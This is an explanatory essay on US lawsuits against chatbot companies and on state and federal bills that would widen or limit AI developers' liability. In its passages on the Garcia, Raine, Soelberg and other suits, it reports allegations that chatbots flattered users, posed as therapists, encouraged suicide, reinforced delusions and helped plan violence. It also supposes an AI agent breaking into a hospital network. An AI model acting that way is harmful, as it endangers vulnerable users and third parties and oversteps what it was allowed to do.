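A family that blames a chatbot for a death can sue the company without waiting for an election or a new law. Megan Garcia did so in October 2024, and by late 2026 others had brought more than a dozen similar suits, most against OpenAI. The plaintiffs have won several early rulings and reached some settlements. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot is defective, so the closest evidence of how a jury might decide comes from a trial over social media.

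### Garcia's complaint

Megan Garcia's eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, when he was 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that these chatbots had presented themselves as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said the app had no way to alert an adult when her son confided suicidal thoughts.

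Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Her claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn and wrongful death.

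The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a plausible legal claim. Conway ruled mostly in Garcia's favour on 21 May 2025, allowing the claims to proceed without deciding whether the app was defective, whether it had caused Sewell's death or whether Google had known of any danger.

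She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The next day the House of Representatives passed its ban on enforcing state AI laws. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ban might limit suits like this one, depending on its final wording.

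### Is the app a product?

Product liability covers products, not services, so the defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products either. Conway ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She mentioned defects such as the app's failure to check users' ages and its lack of a way to report problems. The opinions of a fictional character would not count as product defects under this ruling.

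Lawyers disagree about how much the order settled. The law firm Winston & Strawn reads it as finding that the app is a product when the defect is in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view, says the question remained open. Conway's wording supports Winston & Strawn's reading, at least for that stage of the case. But other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and no appeal court reviewed this one.

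Goldman calls the line between the app and its ideas illusory because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. This seems too strong for an age check, which one can describe without mentioning any conversation, but it is a better objection to claims about flattery. If a company designs a chatbot to agree with whatever a user believes, the defect appears only in the chatbot's words, and a judge would have to decide whether it belongs to the app or to its ideas under Conway's distinction.

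### Is its output protected speech?

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. They said courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product-liability suits against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide, as the think tank AEI explained. They also said a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

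Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, according to the Free Speech Center. But she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". That left the question open, and the company could have raised it again later in the case.

Her reasoning has many critics. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark". The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the harder question is who is speaking. He is probably right that the claim that the output isn't speech will not survive an appeal. But Garcia's case did not depend entirely on that claim. Even if a chatbot's words are speech,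 a court could still hold a company liable for failing to check that a user is an adult.

### Could Google be liable?

Google did not run the app, so Garcia needed a reason to hold it responsible. Conway allowed two.

Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app, its underlying language model. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in building the component into a product and doing so makes the product defective. Conway said Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without.

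Garcia's second theory, aiding and abetting, required that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. It was not enough that Google should have known. Garcia pointed to reports by Google's own researchers on the dangers of its earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, including a warning that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Conway found that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not designed the app "or any component part of it".

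Goldman fears that the component theory could make any company strictly liable if it lets others build on its model. Conway's order is narrower, since she relied on close cooperation between two particular companies. Still, developers such as OpenAI sell access to their models to many app makers and help some of them with the design, so the theory could apply well beyond Google.

Using internal research as evidence could also lead a company's lawyers to advise it to study fewer dangers, so that nobody could later prove what it knew. But ignorance would not protect the company from most of Garcia's claims, which do not require proof of actual knowledge.

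### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with all the remaining defendants. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Conway then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

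The case lasted about 15 months and ended without a decision on what caused Sewell's death. Garcia told senators in September 2025 that she could not read her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets. Her lawyers had seen them. A trial might have taught the public much more about the app's design and about what Google's researchers had told their managers.

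Companies also have some control over which cases produce precedents, because they can settle the ones they expect to lose. Other families can still cite Conway's order, though it would have carried more weight if an appeals court had upheld it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died the following spring. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

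They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people close to him and encouraged him to take his own life. They named both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, and claim that the company designed a defective product, failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about, and put profit ahead of children's safety.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 by attributing Adam's death to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

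The misuse defence looks weak. Product liability law generally requires a company to guard against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's terms of service may show that it disapproved of conversations about self-harm, but it would hardly have written a rule about them unless it expected some users to raise the subject.

OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of his death, but they must persuade a jury that it contributed substantially even though he was already at risk. A jury might see these referrals as proof that the safeguards worked, or might ask why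 OpenAI let the conversations continue after the first few dozen.

OpenAI changed its product without any ruling against it. Thubron reports that after the suit the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, although it relaxed other restrictions on mental health a month later. The risk of bad publicity may have influenced the company as much as the risk of damages.

### The suits that followed

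In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. The table lists the main rulings and settlements in the chatbot cases so far.

| Case | Alleged harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| Four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas | Harm to young people | Settled in January 2026 |
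| Twelve California cases against OpenAI, including Raine | Suicides and psychological harm | Coordinated before one court in early 2026 |
| An anonymous woman v. OpenAI | Stalking by a former boyfriend | In April 2026 a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg v. OpenAI | Suicide after killing his mother | In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue |

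The coordinated cases are the most important of these for OpenAI. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination saves time when many plaintiffs raise the same issues, but it does not decide who is right. By the end of October 2026, there appears to have been no verdict, announced settlement or public trial date.

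The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the cases as the plaintiffs describe them. Five of the eight were over deaths, and only two involved minors. The oldest person who died was 48. Four plaintiffs relied on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people can count as carelessness. They alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because the company says it told its chatbot to do the opposite.

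The ages matter politically because legislators have mostly talked about chatbots as a danger to children, and the savings clauses in proposed federal laws tend to protect child-safety laws. If Congress adopted a broad enough ban with such a clause, a teenager's parents might keep a claim that the parents of a 23-year-old would lose.

These suits rely mostly on older, general law rather than newer statutes such as California's SB 243, which gives injured users a right to sue. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, and predicts that this description will decide the case if a court accepts it. It would decide the product-liability claims, but the negligence claims could survive because a company can be careless in providing a service.

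In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, as the project now calls itself, filed three more suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. One was over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. The other two were for adults, now recovering, who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

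Wan used GPT-4o, the model whose design is at issue in the coordinated cases. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any jury finding that it was defective would come after the company had been selling other models for some time.

### Suits over violence against others

Some lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to people who never used ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Their estates sued separately, and both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him.

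OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the son's case because the mother's was already under way in a state court, but he refused. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he thought ChatGPT's design might have led to one of the deaths, Adams's or her son's, without necessarily having led to the other.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes two more such cases. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman and either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case for lack of evidence. That may make his suit harder to win, although a civil claim needs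 less proof than a criminal one.

OpenAI's terms-of-service defence is weakest in these cases, because Adams and Joshi's husband had not agreed to any terms. But the law usually holds the murderer responsible for a murder, and the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the crime and could have done something about it. In the stalking case, the company's knowledge may be easier to establish. The woman's lawyers said OpenAI had refused for months to act, while OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account the day it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

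### Suits by states

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 over practices it called unfair or deceptive, according to psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026). Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes Florida's claims as product liability and failure to warn, and suggests that such suits may eventually matter more than the roughly 100 copyright cases against AI companies.

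States are usually better able than families to pay for a long case, and they have less reason to accept a confidential settlement. A state that sues over deceptive claims also does not normally have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can argue that a company falsely told the public its product was safe.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames you in a Facebook comment, you can sue the user but generally not Facebook. For decades this law has been the technology industry's main protection against lawsuits over online content.

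Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, which makes it a poor fit for chatbots. Users write the prompts and other people wrote the training text, but neither group wrote the chatbot's answers. The defendants in Garcia v. Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the claim that the app was not a product.

The two defences are also in tension. A company that claims free-speech rights in a chatbot's words comes close to admitting that the words are its own, but Section 230 protects it only for content that others provided. Goldman observes that the defendants in Garcia emphasised their users' right to listen and so avoided taking a position on whether they were publishing anything. He thinks they also gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments in doing so.

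National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230 in the coordinated cases, but considers the defense highly unlikely to succeed because the plaintiffs are challenging the chatbots' design features. The defense might be stronger where a chatbot mostly repeats a web page that someone else wrote.

### What a social-media jury decided

Plaintiffs tested the argument about design before a California jury in 2026. Thousands of cases accuse social-media companies of designing their platforms in ways that harm young people's mental health. The court first held a "bellwether" trial of a single plaintiff's claims to see how juries would respond, and jury selection began on 27 January, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reported that Snap and TikTok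 settled before the trial started. The jury found the other two companies, Meta and YouTube, liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars.

On 9 June the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. According to Mondaq, the judge had repeatedly told jurors not to hold the companies liable for anything Section 230 protects. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content, and applied the same distinction between design and content to the First Amendment. Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

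The verdict is encouraging for families like the Raines, because a jury heard a case about design, addiction and a young person's mental health, and blamed the companies. It also shows that Conway's distinction can hold up through a full trial. But the comparison has limits, some of which help the plaintiffs and some the defendants.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle for the chatbot plaintiffs than for social-media plaintiffs, and their evidence may be more direct. A social-media plaintiff has to show what years of scrolling did to her, whereas the Raines have a record of what ChatGPT wrote to their son. But that record makes the First Amendment a bigger problem for them. If an endless feed is harmful, it is harmful regardless of what appears in it. In most chatbot cases, the alleged harm came from particular sentences, so OpenAI can argue that the plaintiffs are really objecting to content.

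The kind of injury also matters. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit over addictive design against the gambling company DraftKings, ruling that the state's product-liability law required a physical injury. A death meets that requirement, but the two adults who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic might have had more trouble if they had sued in New York instead of California.

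Lawsuits by school districts may provide a second test. In February 2026 a federal judge in Oakland refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against four social-media companies. More than 1,000 other districts have made similar claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). If districts can recover what they spent on students' mental health, they may well sue chatbot companies too.

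### Who is behind the suits

The main organisations came to AI from campaigns against other technology. Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to bring product-liability claims against social-media companies. It represented Garcia with the Tech Justice Law Project, whose director, Meetali Jain, was co-counsel. Tech Justice Law says its purpose is to win justice for communities that technology products have harmed. It lists "AI Safety" among its issues, but the cases it describes concern chatbots' effects on their users.

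Most of the other lawyers work at private firms. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, Adams's estate and the woman in the stalking case, says its AI suits concern either deaths and injuries or copyright. AEI notes that many firms now advertise for clients with claims about AI and suicide. Lawyers in such cases usually take a share of any damages, so the suits would probably continue even if every campaign group lost interest.

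None of these organisations presents catastrophic risk as its reason for suing. The closest link is through the Center for Humane Technology, which published a joint statement with Jain after Conway's ruling. Its co-founder Tristan Harris has warned about both present-day harms and catastrophic risk. A lawyer at McKool Smith, which filed two of the October suits with Tech Justice Law, said they were further evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped". People who fear catastrophe often use that slogan, but this lawyer was representing clients who had suffered delusions.

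The suits are therefore weak evidence of an alliance. Whether they help people worried about catastrophe depends on the legal tools they leave behind.

### What the suits could do about catastrophic risk

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that no current American law requires it to publish. If the coordinated cases go to trial, the plaintiffs will want to know what OpenAI's staff found when they tested GPT-4o, who decided to release it and whether anyone objected. The answers would show how the company weighs safety against releasing models quickly, which matters as much for a model that could help with a cyberattack as for one that flatters its users. But courts can keep evidence secret, as they have with Adam Raine's chat logs, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees any of it.

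A ruling that chatbots are products would be more lasting, since a hospital could cite it after an AI agent broke into its network. Conway's order would help the hospital less than it might seem to, because she excluded ideas and expressions. Still, an agent that breaks into a network takes an action, so it would probably count as a product under her order. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon only provides information, which its developer could argue she excluded.

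The suits over violence may be the more useful precedents because they resemble many imagined catastrophes, in which a developer releases a model, a user gets its help to commit a crime, and the victims are strangers. The California Chamber of Commerce fought SB 1047 largely because its members did not want to be held responsible for what other people did with their models. If Joshi wins, courts will have imposed some of that responsibility without a new statute. If she loses because the court holds the gunman solely responsible, the victims of a much larger attack may lose for the same reason.

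Insurers could add to the pressure, because they have a reason to ask how an AI developer they cover against lawsuits tests its models, and to charge more if the answers are poor. But they might exclude such claims from their policies. If they do cover them, they will base their prices on the harms they have seen, which so far include suicides and psychosis but not catastrophes such as pandemics.

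Lawsuits are also limited because someone has to be hurt first, and a string of victories would not change that. If a laboratory runs a dangerous model on its own computers and nothing goes wrong, no family or hospital has an injury to sue over, however reckless the laboratory was. A state might sue if the laboratory had lied about its precautions, but that would not punish it for taking the risk. Garcia told senators that Sewell's death was preventable, and asked Congress for safety testing and crisis protocols as well as protection of the right to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a federal product-liability bill, would directly address only the right to sue.

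Lawsuits also work only if the defendant can pay. OpenAI could probably cover $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's SB 53, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. If a disaster would already bankrupt a developer, the threat of a larger judgment gives it no further reason to be careful, so lawsuits do least to deter the worst outcomes. Much less damage would bankrupt a small developer. Lawsuits over ten deaths could bankrupt a start-up with a few million dollars and a dangerous model, so it would have little more to lose financially from causing a thousand.

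## American bills to widen or limit developers' liability

In 2024 Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law in New York, proposed a way for lawsuits to deter disasters too large for any developer to pay for. He argued that when a company's AI causes a small harm that the company can afford to cover, a court should also charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. No American legislature appears to have adopted the idea. Legislators have introduced simpler bills that would make developers easier or harder to sue. Two became law in California, AB 316 and SB 813, but neither changed much about who can win a lawsuit.

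### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Weil's proposal belongs to tort law, which lets injured people sue over wrongs such as negligence. He had worked mainly on climate change law, as Filan (2024) noted in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate the victims. Ordinary damages cover only harm that has happened, so a company never pays for this part of the risk.

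*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, criticizes current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for rarely letting courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. Courts normally use these damages to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would use them to make a company pay for risking harm that it could never compensate afterwards.

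Suppose a company releases an AI agent with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. No court could collect $10 trillion, but the agent might also cause ten smaller accidents that the company can afford to pay for. If courts add $1 million to the damages in each of those cases, the company pays the full $10 million. In general, the extra charge per case is p × H ÷ n, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do and n is the expected number of smaller cases.

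The charge can change which precautions are worth buying. Suppose each accident does $200,000 of damage, and a $5 million safeguard would halve both the number of accidents and the chance of catastrophe. With ordinary damages, the company expects to pay $2 million in total, so the safeguard would save it only $1 million, less than its price. With the extra damages, the company expects to pay $12 million, so the safeguard would save it $6 million. The safeguard is also worth $6 million to society, because it prevents $1 million in accident damage and $5 million in expected damage from catastrophe.

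But the company would save the same $6 million with a safeguard that halved the accidents and left the catastrophe just as likely. Weil concedes this problem in a reply to a reader, writing that companies might have strong incentives to eliminate "warning shots", the small accidents that reveal a larger danger, without doing much about the danger itself. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk.

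Under this condition, only some victims of present-day harms could collect the extra damages. A hospital whose network an AI agent had broken into probably could, because better control over agents would also help prevent much larger attacks. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot probably could not, because a better suicide-prevention protocol would not reduce the risk from biological weapons. But Weil also proposes strict liability, under which the parents would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

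### Can courts do this?

Nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If a jury thought it was one in 100,000, the extra charge in the example would be $10 million per case. If the jury thought it was one in ten million, the charge would be $100,000. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than this factor of 100. One can reply that courts now charge nothing for the risk, which is almost certainly wrong too. But high estimates would run into constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation or more. In the example, where the loss is $200,000, an extra $1 million is five times the compensation and an extra $10 million is fifty times.

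Insolvency is a problem in the smaller cases too, since a start-up with a few million dollars could not pay many of these charges. Weil proposes compulsory insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for one of his talks, describes a requirement that would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer would need enough money to cover only the smaller cases and their charges, not a catastrophe, and would have a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards before insuring it. Legislators might have to change insurance law first, because California, for example, generally does not let companies insure against punitive damages.

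Weil proposes strict liability because negligence is difficult to prove. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and makes people pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions. An activity must be uncommon as well as dangerous to qualify. Using AI is now very common, but few companies train frontier models, so the comparison fits developers better than their customers.

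Victims would still have to prove causation, and a developer whose agent broke into a hospital's network could blame the person who gave the agent its instructions.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments bring in proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with what he sees as the main problem of frontier AI, which is that companies create risks for other people without bearing the cost.

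The three critics seem right about dangers that arrive without smaller accidents first. In the formula, n would be zero, and there would be no case in which to charge the company. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might well pose such a danger. Weil's argument is stronger for AI agents, because many small break-ins are likely to come before a very large one.

Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass. The second doubt looks justified so far. Even SB 1047, which the industry fought mainly over liability, limited its fines to a share of a model's computing costs, however much harm the model could cause.

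### Bills that would widen liability

The table lists the main American bills on developers' liability and their outcomes.

| Bill | Effect on lawsuits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Makes AI systems products and lets injured people sue under federal law | No floor vote |
| Rhode Island's strict-liability bill (2025) | Makes developers liable to people other than users, without proof of carelessness | Did not pass |
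| HB 5044 (Illinois, 2026) | Makes chatbots products and their providers strictly liable | Still in committee in May 2026 |
| AB 316 (California, 2025) | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Law |
| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Protects developers when professionals use their AI for clients | No floor vote |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Protects frontier developers from claims over catastrophes | Stuck in the Senate |
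| SB 813 (California, 2025–26) | Originally protected makers and users of certified AI; now makes audits relevant evidence | Law, without the protection |

Richard Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, the same month that Megan Garcia told senators about her son's death. The bill would classify AI systems as products by statute. Judge Conway had only partly resolved whether they are products in Garcia's case. An injured person could sue a developer for careless design, for failing to warn of a danger, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last claim would not require proof of carelessness. State and federal attorneys general could also sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to make users give up their rights.

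The sponsors spoke mainly about children, but they did not limit the bill to children or chatbots, so victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent could sue under it too. Hawley was also working on a federal programme to evaluate AI risks, so at least one sponsor wanted laws on both present-day harms and catastrophic risk. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill.

Rhode Island's legislators considered a bill closer to Weil's strict liability. It would have required the developer of a large model to compensate people who had never used the model if it did something that would be wrongful for a person to do. Such a law would help the victims of a large attack, most of whom have no connection to the developer, more than it would help a family like the Raines, whose son used the product himself.

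Other proposals covered only chatbots. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified on 4 May 2026 in favour of Illinois's HB 5044, which legislators had based on EPIC's model bill. EPIC (2026) called it a step towards "justice for people who have suffered severe harm" from chatbots. Sue Rezin, a Republican state senator, also filed a chatbot bill in Illinois and argued that minors needed guardrails, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). Neither woman based her case on catastrophic risk.

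AB 316, by the Democratic assembly member Maggy Krell, is the only bill in this group that became law. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, the day he vetoed the stricter of California's two chatbot bills. The law bars defendants who developed, altered or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault.

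The law may matter little in the chatbot cases, because OpenAI's main answer to the Raines was that Adam had misused ChatGPT. It could matter more as companies give AI agents longer tasks with less supervision. A company whose agent broke into a hospital's network would have an obvious reason to say it never told the agent to do so.

The Governor of California (2025) nevertheless announced AB 316 as part of a package to protect children online, alongside bills on cyberbullying and sexual deepfakes. AB 316, which became law, would also help the victims of a large accident. It is a small example of one provision addressing both present-day harms and catastrophic risk, though nothing suggests that it needed the rest of the package to pass.

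### Protection in return for disclosure

In June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act, which would have made AI developers immune from civil suits over mistakes by systems that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish how it had tested the system and what instructions governed its behaviour, and keep this information up to date. The immunity would not have covered recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

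Under Lummis's bill, a patient whose doctor had relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could have sued the doctor but usually not the developer. Lummis reasoned that professionals remain responsible for their own judgment and need to know a tool's limits to use it well. The bill would not have affected the suits by Garcia or the Raines, because neither involved a professional. Like the AI LEAD Act, it does not seem to have reached a vote.

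Illinois's SB 3444 dealt directly with catastrophes. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2026. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing power that cost over $100 million. The bill said that its developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it met three conditions:

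- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

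The bill would have reduced developers' liability as the damage rose. If a careless developer released a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, 99 injured people could sue for negligence, but 100 could not if the developer had published its protocol and report and was not reckless. This is the reverse of Weil's proposal, which would make companies pay in small cases because they cannot pay in large ones. The bill also conflicts with the idea behind AB 316, because a developer could more easily have qualified for protection if its model acted on its own.

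The conditions were not hard to meet. The protocol only had to include a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing procedures and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. As in SB 53, the developer decided what to promise. It could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill did not require an outside audit.

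Families suing over a single death would normally have kept their claims. But the definition of critical harm, unlike SB 53, did not require the 100 deaths or injuries to come from one incident. A company whose chatbot had contributed to a hundred suicides might therefore have tried to claim protection by arguing that encouraging a suicide is a crime. A court might well have rejected this argument, because the user's part in each conversation could count as human intervention.

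Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because reckless developers and those responsible for smaller harms would still have been liable. But the bill would have removed negligence, the usual basis for suing over an accident, as grounds for suing over the worst accidents.

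Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 53, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll came from opponents of the liability bill, and a question about exempting companies suggests a broader exemption than the bill contained, though few voters probably wanted any exemption.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote on the bill. Senators extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Illinois law that requires annual audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI therefore supported both a bill to reduce its liability for catastrophes and one to increase outside scrutiny of how it prevents them. These positions are compatible, since a company may accept inspections more readily than lawsuits.

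### How SB 813 lost its protection from suits

California's SB 813 originally contained a broader liability shield than SB 3444. Jerry McNerney, who also wrote the vetoed bill on automated discipline at work, introduced it in 2025 for Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications as safe. Certification would have been a complete defence in suits over personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers.

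To win approval, an organisation had to explain how it would deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. But its certificate would have protected companies in ordinary injury cases too. The committee's staff pointed out that if a certified companion chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, his family could not sue the company for negligence, even under the right to sue in SB 243. The developer's customers would also have been immune. In another of the staff's examples, a company kept certified driverless cars on the road after noticing serious safety problems, and a pedestrian died. Her family could not have sued either the car company or the developer.

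The staff thought this "near total immunity" would discourage companies from looking for dangers once they had a certificate, since knowing about a danger could only make their conduct look intentional. They also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

The Children's Advocacy Institute, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and TechEquity made a similar case in a joint letter. Their example was an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane, a much larger harm than a chatbot suicide. They said developers should remain liable for harms including scams, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and "additional catastrophic risks". The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards.

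The bill's supporters included academics and AI experts, some of whom the staff had quoted on AI's dangers. They argued that the technology changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write standards more quickly. So in 2025 some people who took AI's dangers seriously supported a liability shield that a child-advocacy group opposed. This is the closest these bills come to competition over legal tools, although the supporters signed as individuals and may have cared more about the standards than the shield.

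TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce all opposed the bill, even though it offered their members immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise for the job. TechNet preferred established standards bodies, and both groups objected to industry's exclusion from the certifying organisations. The three associations evidently did not think the protection was worth a new certification system they could not control.

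McNerney weakened the protection in stages.

| Version | What a company gained in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
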